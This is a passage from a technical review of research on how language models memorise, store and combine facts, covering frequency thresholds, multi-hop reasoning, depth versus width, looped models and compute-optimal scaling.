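Other studies found the same kind of loss with ordinary documents. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes models that saw a document once during training on the OLMo 2 recipe. Measurements during the run showed the document's trace fading as the model processed further text. At the end of the run, early documents were still as detectable as later ones, because the later ones arrived when the learning rate was low and so left a weaker trace to begin with.

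*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) also varied when a model sees a text. The researchers inserted invented biographies, book passages and test questions into the pretraining text, some once and others up to 256 times. When they inserted the material only in the first quarter of the run, a 1-billion-parameter model had not memorised it by the end. When they inserted it only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when the insertions were spread over the whole run.

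In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026) tested how spare capacity affects forgetting. They trained small models on English and Spanish text and then fine-tuned them on Spanish alone. Training a model on samples it had generated itself nearly eliminated forgetting unless the model was already close to capacity, since a full model could learn something new only by overwriting something old.

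Text learned early in training can also compete for capacity with text learned later. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) reports that, among models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, long early training on one kind of text can make the smaller ones worse at learning another kind later, while the larger ones use a more separate set of units for the later text. Developers often put code and mathematics late in pretraining, so a small model may learn less from this material than its exposure would suggest.

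### Planting facts instead of tasks

The planted tasks are skills that apply to any pair of words. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) instead planted facts, which are closer to what a two-hop question needs. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, they mixed biographies of invented people into web text and trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

When biographies made up a fixed share of the training text, models below a certain size recalled almost none of the facts in them, while models just above that size recalled more than 60%. A 70-million-parameter model learned almost nothing about 320,000 people when their biographies made up 25% of the text or less, but improved steadily above 30%. At a share of 20%, its accuracy stayed near zero even when it was trained 16 times as long and had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

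Gu and colleagues explain this with the same size penalty as in the loss formula. Additional capacity is worth what it saves in loss. Spent on web text, a little more capacity saves an amount proportional to 1/M^(α+1), where M is the model's size, so the saving shrinks as the model grows. Spent on a fact, it saves an amount proportional to how often the fact appears. A model should therefore begin to store a fact only when

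frequency of the fact > constant / M^(α+1)

They tested this with 10,000 people whose biographies appeared at very different rates. The lowest rate at which a model learned a biography was proportional to model size to the power of −1.15, close to the −1.28 that the theory predicted. A model ten times as large could therefore learn facts about 14 times as rare. Within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models also knew less popular real facts. The minimum popularity fell roughly as a power of model size, with a different exponent in each family.

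If this is right, ten times as much text of the same kind does little for facts below the threshold, because their share of the text stays the same. Wei and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on both 100 and 500 billion tokens, with the same inserted texts. Texts that appeared 16 times were memorised more strongly in the smaller corpus. Adding code or other text that never mentions a fact can therefore make the fact harder to learn, even if the number of mentions stays the same. The larger models also memorised texts after fewer repetitions.

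Larger models seem able to memorise rarer sequences, but size doesn't seem to change how models learn. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) counted how many times models had to see a sequence before they memorised it. This number fell as the sequence's rank rose, with higher ranks meaning rarer sequences. The same power law described the fall in models of every size, but larger models followed it to higher ranks.

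### What carries over to joined facts

The planted comparison task resembles the inductive form of out-of-context reasoning. The model has to infer a hidden order from thousands of separate examples, as the fine-tuned models did with the unnamed cities, and apply it to a pair it has never seen. Huang and colleagues confirmed that a model had done this by finding a single direction in the first layer that placed the words in order. Swapping its value between examples changed the answer as predicted 96% of the time. A similar threshold also appears with natural facts. Among the OLMo-2 models that Chan and colleagues studied, only those with 13 and 32 billion parameters learned to compare countries by area.

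The test is narrower than real out-of-context reasoning because the test pairs have exactly the same format as the planted examples, whereas a question about a fact usually differs from the text the model learned it from. Experiments by Wei and colleagues suggest that this difference matters. Their models memorised benchmark questions inserted in the pretraining text, but in most cases did no better on other questions from the same benchmark. On one benchmark, they did worse on the memorised questions in a new format than on questions they had never seen.

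Neither planted task requires a model to recall one stated fact and use it to look up another, but overwriting could also affect this ability. Models trained from scratch could use a fact as the second step of a chain only if the training text had already used it that way, and such uses are rarer than plain statements of the fact. In a small model, what is learned from one such use should fade before the next occurs, even when the fact itself is frequent enough to remember. The model would then have a low composition rate despite good recall, and a larger model trained on the same text would do better. That would fit the rise in composition rate with size in the OLMo-2 family. But this is an extrapolation, and nobody has planted two-hop facts at controlled rates in the training text of models of several sizes.

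The experiment also provides little evidence about whether width or depth matters. From the 20M model upwards, Huang and colleagues increased the width but kept the depth at 16 layers. Their theory concerns width too, which determines how many features fit side by side but doesn't obviously help with two look-ups in a row.

Huang and colleagues suggest that raising the frequency of a task might be a more efficient way to teach it than enlarging the model. Gu and colleagues found evidence for this when teaching models facts. Their model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies, even when these made up 30% of its training text. When they discarded half of the biographies so that the rest appeared more often, accuracy over the full set rose to 37%. They also tested real Wikipedia biographies, adding very short versions of each person's key details while keeping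 the total share of biographical text the same. When the short versions came to 30% of the length of the originals, the model learned about 20 times as many facts.

A developer can increase the frequency only of facts chosen in advance. Giving some facts a larger share of the training text leaves a smaller share for others, and the model that learned half of the biographies could not have learned the other half. A larger model lowers how often any fact or combination must appear to be learned, including those that nobody thought to repeat.

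## How large a model a given body of facts requires

If larger models can learn rarer facts and combinations, a given body of facts should need a model of some minimum size. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that size in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*. They wrote their facts as a knowledge graph, a network of entities in which each fact is a labelled link between two of them. They trained the models on one link at a time, then asked them to supply missing links that followed from the ones they had seen.

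For example, if a graph records that A is B's father and B is C's father, a model should be able to infer that A is C's grandfather. This is harder than a two-hop question, because a question about C's grandfather doesn't mention fathers. The model must also have inferred from other families that a father's father is a grandfather.

### The smallest model that is good enough

The researchers began with FB15K-237, a graph of 310,116 facts about 14,505 real entities. They presented the facts as sentences written by GPT-4, as sentences from templates, and as triples of random numbers such as "1254, 22, 765". They trained models with 0.3 million to 1.3 billion parameters on each version and tested them on 1,000 missing links, with ten options per question.

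Training error fell steadily as models grew, but after long training, error on the missing links fell with model size only up to a point and then rose. The smallest models lacked the capacity to learn the graph, while the largest overfitted. The pattern was noisy with sentences but clear with random numbers, so the later experiments used only numbers.

A U-shaped curve depends on when training stops. Wang and colleagues therefore scored each model by its best checkpoint and defined the optimal size as the smallest that comes within a small tolerance ε of the best result any size can reach:

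optimal size = min { N : lowest error with N parameters ≤ lowest error at any size + ε }

They proved that the optimal model size for a limited training budget settles at this value as training gets longer, provided that every smaller model stays worse by a fixed margin. More training at first lowered the size needed because small models caught up, but after that it made no difference.

To learn what determines the optimal size, the researchers generated artificial graphs from logical rules, then changed the graphs' properties. Each rule chains two to four links. One rule might be that a place lies in a region if a neighbouring place does.

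| Property they increased | Range | Optimal size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of facts | 10,000 to 100,000 | rose | rose |
| Kinds of relation | 10 to 100 | rose | rose |
| Ratio of inferable facts to basic ones | 0.1 to 0.9 | rose, then levelled off | rose, then levelled off |
| Number of rules | 5 to 50 | hardly changed | changed |
| Number of entities | 1,000 to 10,000 | rose | mostly fell |

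The last row mixes two changes, because the number of facts rose tenfold along with the number of entities.

More data can therefore raise or lower the required model size. Repeating the same facts let a smaller model suffice, down to a minimum size, whereas adding new facts raised both the accuracy a model could reach and the size it needed to reach it.

The U-shape may have little bearing on large language models. At 1,024 links per training step, a model saw each link in a 100,000-link graph about 100 times in 10,000 steps, far more often than most facts appear in a large model's training text. Wang and colleagues also trained without weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values. In the grokking experiments, weight decay favoured joining over memorising, and the jump came only after hundreds of thousands of steps. Some of the larger models might have improved with more training, which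 would change the best achievable result and perhaps the optimal size.

Not every study finds such a curve. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), models of intermediate width learned to draw analogies more readily than narrower or wider ones, but accuracy on questions that combine relations improved steadily with size.

### Graph search entropy

Wang and colleagues wanted one number for a graph's complexity that would predict the optimal size. They proposed graph search entropy:

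H(G) = Nₑ (log λ + Hʳ(G))

Nₑ is the number of entities. The part in brackets measures, in bits, how unpredictable each step is in a random walk that follows the links as randomly as the graph allows. The first term covers which entity comes next. λ is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, which records which entities link to which. The number of n-step routes grows roughly as λⁿ, so λ acts as the typical number of links to choose from at each step.

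The second term covers the kind of relation that the wanderer follows:

Hʳ(G) = −Σᵢ ρᵢ Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ log Sᵢⱼ

Here ρᵢ is the share of time spent at entity i, and Sᵢⱼ is the probability of leaving it by a link of kind j.

Suppose a graph has 10,000 entities, each with four outgoing links that lead to different entities and have different labels. Then λ is 4, which gives 2 bits for the next entity. The relation is also one of four, which gives another 2 bits. The total is 4 bits per entity, or 40,000 bits for the graph.

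Across the artificial graphs, the optimal model size rose linearly with graph search entropy, which accounted for 85% of the variation in optimal size (R² = 0.85). Each additional bit of entropy required about 124 more parameters, or about 0.008 bits per parameter. If we ignore the line's intercept, the example graph would need a model with about 5 million parameters. The line also came close to the observed optimal size for FB15K-237, which was not used to fit the line. This is encouraging, but FB15K-237 is only one real graph, and its names were replaced by random numbers.

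The supporting theory is weaker than the empirical fit. Wang and colleagues prove that the optimal size must grow in proportion to this entropy, but only for a model that predicts the final entity from the first entity alone, whereas the test questions also include the relation.

The test may also reward guessing. The researchers chose the nine wrong options at random, while the right answer comes from a graph in which new links favour well-connected entities. A model could therefore beat chance by picking the option it has seen most often with that relation. The measured size would then partly reflect how large a model must be to learn which entities are common.

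### Two bits or 0.008

The figure of 0.008 bits per parameter is about 1/250 of the 2 bits that Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found for stored facts, but the two teams counted different things.

Allen-Zhu and Li calculated how much information it takes to write the facts down. They drew each invented person's details from lists that allow about 2 × 10¹⁴ combinations, or 47.6 bits per person. They then subtracted the information the model hadn't learned. If a model gives the right university a probability of 50%, it is missing one bit. Facts about a million people take about 55 million bits, including the information about which names exist. Models with at least one parameter per 1.8 bits learned nearly everything, so about 30 million parameters should be enough. For a given number of parameters, width and depth made almost no difference. The models could also answer questions about the facts instead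 of only reciting the text.

The example graph contains 40,000 facts. Identifying one of 10,000 entities takes 13.3 bits, so recording where every link leads takes about 530,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model could store that in about 270,000 parameters. Wang and colleagues' line gives 5 million, about 19 times as many, which is a much smaller gap than the factor of 250.

Most of the apparent gap comes from the units. Graph search entropy reflects how many links lead from an entity, but not which of the 10,000 entities each link reaches. In this example it also counts the same choice twice, since choosing one of the four entities already settles the relation. The 0.008 figure therefore does not measure how much knowledge a parameter holds. Wang and colleagues note that the two are different kinds of entropy, and that reasoning over facts is much harder than memorising them.

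The number of times a model sees each fact could account for some of the remaining gap. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed about 1,000 exposures per fact to reach 2 bits per parameter, and stored about half as much after 100. Many of Wang and colleagues' runs made roughly 100 passes. Useless text also reduced what Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored. When it made up seven of every eight training tokens, capacity for the useful facts fell twentyfold at 100 exposures. Putting a special marker, much like a website's name, before the useful passages cut the loss to twofold. A developer therefore can't use a fixed number of bits per parameter to work out how large a model a real corpus needs.

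Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, measured the joining of facts on the same scale as their storage. Each of their invented people had 17 relations to other people and 4 other properties, which makes 21 single facts and 357 possible two-hop questions per person. They considered three ways in which a model could answer:

- memorise all 357 answers separately
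- store the 21 facts once and use the same copy for both hops
- store the facts twice, with the second copy in later layers, which makes 42 facts

The third method best matched how much models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters learned. When the models wrote out their steps, the results matched storing a single copy of the facts. These results suggest that combining facts without written steps roughly doubles the storage the facts need, a substantial increase but far less than 250-fold.

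Tests on new questions agreed with the storage estimate. The models could answer unseen combinations of facts only if each fact had already appeared in the same position in some other two-hop question. The evidence is still weak in places because every question came from one template, results were less consistent for models with 12 layers than for those with 4, and the researchers could not find the bridge entity in the models' internal states.

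When Johnston and colleagues gave each person only 4 relations, some small models used their capacity to memorise two-hop answers and never learned to combine facts, although they had enough capacity for this more efficient method. Each two-hop question contributed more to the training error than each single fact, so the mix of training data led these models to memorise.

### Longer chains

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how the amount of data and the number of layers a model needs grow with the number of hops. They trained the smallest GPT-2 design (12 layers) from scratch on profiles of 500 invented people with 20 relations each, along with questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" They then tested it on combinations it had never seen. The table shows how many training questions the model needed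 to answer more than 80% of the new ones correctly.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 or fewer | 50% or less |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% |

Each additional hop required about ten times as many training questions. After training on a million four-hop questions, the model reached only 6.3% accuracy. Yao and colleagues call the growth exponential, but they tested only a few training-set sizes, and the two-hop figure is an upper limit.

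Most of the growth in the number of training questions needed came from the number of possible combinations rather than the length of the chain. When the researchers allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, 20,000 questions were enough for four-hop reasoning. The models trained on smaller sets lacked different combinations. More repetition would not have helped, because they already went through their data many more times in the same number of steps.

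Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment on a smaller set of 250 people, with models of up to 770 million parameters. Models of every size first passed 80% with the same amount of data, 20,000 questions for three hops and 80,000 for four. This is some of the clearest evidence that combination exposure matters independently of size, but it comes from single runs, and the models were much larger than such a small set of facts requires.

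When the model learned two-hop questions first, then three-hop and then four-hop, it needed only 100,000 four-hop questions instead of 2 million. Including the 132,000 easier questions, the total was about a ninth as large. Mixing the same easier questions in from the start helped only a little. Yao and colleagues found that the model trained in stages built the early look-ups first and added later ones on top.

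### Why depth matters

Yao and colleagues also varied the number of layers on the smaller set, using the amounts of data that had been enough for 12 layers.

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

A longer chain required more layers because the model looked up one entity after another as it moved through them. When researchers replaced the first bridge entity in the 12-layer model's internal states with another, the answer changed most if they did so in the first layer. For the second bridge entity, the second and third layers mattered most, and later entities depended on later layers.

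Yao and colleagues proved a lower limit on depth for some sets of relations:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

L is the number of layers, k the number of hops, p the bits of precision per number, d the width and H the number of attention heads, which move information between words. The proof assumes that the starting person doesn't affect where the model attends. For the GPT-2 design at 16 bits, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the formula would require a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops. The formula shows that depth eventually has to grow with the number of hops, but it doesn't explain why four hops needed four or five layers, for which the experiments are much better evidence.

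The formula also implies that width can replace depth. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a network can work with few bits in its layers if the list of numbers representing each entity is large enough to hold every answer reachable from it. In Yao and colleagues' larger data, the one-hop and two-hop answers for one person come to about 2,800 bits. GPT-2's 768 numbers per entity could hold these, since at 16 bits each they have room for about 12,300 bits. Adding the three-hop answers raises the total to about 56,000 bits, which would not fit. Width could therefore replace depth for short chains, but the width required grows quickly as chains get longer.

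### Parameter count is not one variable

Looped models run the same layers more than once, which adds depth without adding parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) compares them with ordinary models on storing facts and combining them. On the invented biographies, models of 1 to 40 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter whether they ran their layers once or four times. On Yao and colleagues' three-hop questions, a six-layer model that ran its layers several times needed fewer different training questions to learn the task than one that ran them once.

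The difference was larger on a test of nested arithmetic without written steps. On the longest expressions, an ordinary model with 12 layers was right 35% of the time, while a model with three layers used four times was right 92% of the time with the same amount of computation. Looping therefore greatly improved the model's ability to use what it had stored, without increasing how much it could store.

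Models trained on real text show a similar split. A looped model with 1.4 billion parameters beat the ordinary Qwen3 model with 4 billion on a test of mathematics problems, 82% to 60%, but trailed it on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 67% to 73%. The two models also had different training text. *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) made a better-controlled comparison, using models matched on parameters and computation, and found that looping mainly helped with mathematics, while adding a separate memory helped with commonsense questions.

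Loops may also let a model follow longer chains than those in its training data. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports that extra passes at test time let models trained from scratch follow deeper chains, although too many passes hurt performance on the hardest ones. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) describes the number of passes needed as rising in steps with chain length.

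How many facts a model can store depends mostly on its total parameter count, while its ability to join them depends more on how many look-ups it can do in sequence. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts lost only a factor of 1.3 in capacity, although it used just 8.8% of its parameters at a time. A change of architecture can also improve storage without improving the ability to join facts. Allen-Zhu reports that linear models with extra connections between neighbouring tokens stored about 40% more bits per parameter than Transformers, but even the largest linear models failed the two-hop test with the facts in the prompt.

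This complicates Wang and colleagues' optimal size, because their models vary in both width and depth. The model with 5.3 million parameters has eight layers, and the next one up, with 10.5 million, is twice as wide but has only four. Their rules form chains of up to four links, so by Yao and colleagues' results the larger model could be worse at the longest chains. A single curve of error against parameter count can't show whether a model had too little storage or too few layers, and the figure of 124 parameters per bit might be different if the researchers had added only width or only depth.

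### Knowledge, reasoning and a fixed budget

With a limited compute budget, a developer usually has to choose between a larger model and more training text. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) asked in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* whether the best choice depends on the skill. At their smallest budget, doubling the model from 100 million to 200 million parameters halved the text it could process, from 10 billion tokens to 5 billion. They trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine budgets and found which size did best on each of 19 tests.

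Roberts and colleagues found that larger models trained on less text than the standard rule recommends did best on knowledge questions, while smaller models trained on more text did best on programming tests. They checked whether the mix of training text had caused this, since 58% of it was rich in facts and only 20% contained code. Even with equal shares of relevant text, the best models for knowledge questions had more parameters. They suggest that facts are harder to compress than code.

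They used programming as a stand-in for reasoning, partly to avoid defining reasoning, and they acknowledge that other kinds may behave differently, as out-of-context reasoning probably does. A programming problem usually states most of what the solver needs, whereas a two-hop question, like a knowledge question, requires the model to recall every fact. If models need a second copy of each fact, two-hop questions should require more parameters than plain recall.

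Learning to join the facts takes more data, as Yao and colleagues showed when their larger models needed as many different questions as the smaller ones. But Roberts and colleagues' "more data" means more tokens of the same mixture, which adds joined statements only at the rate they occur in natural text. If those statements are scarce, a developer could spend the whole budget on text and still provide too few. A larger model would then have room for second copies of the facts, but the text would never teach it to make them. Nobody has yet run Roberts and colleagues' comparison on two-hop questions to find the best balance between model size and data.

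The best model size probably depends on the training text. In Roberts and colleagues' smallest-budget runs, raising the share of relevant text increased the best model size for both skills, and more so for knowledge. Wang and colleagues also found that the best size increased when they added facts or inferable links to their graphs. A developer who improves the training text for a skill may therefore have more reason to enlarge the model.
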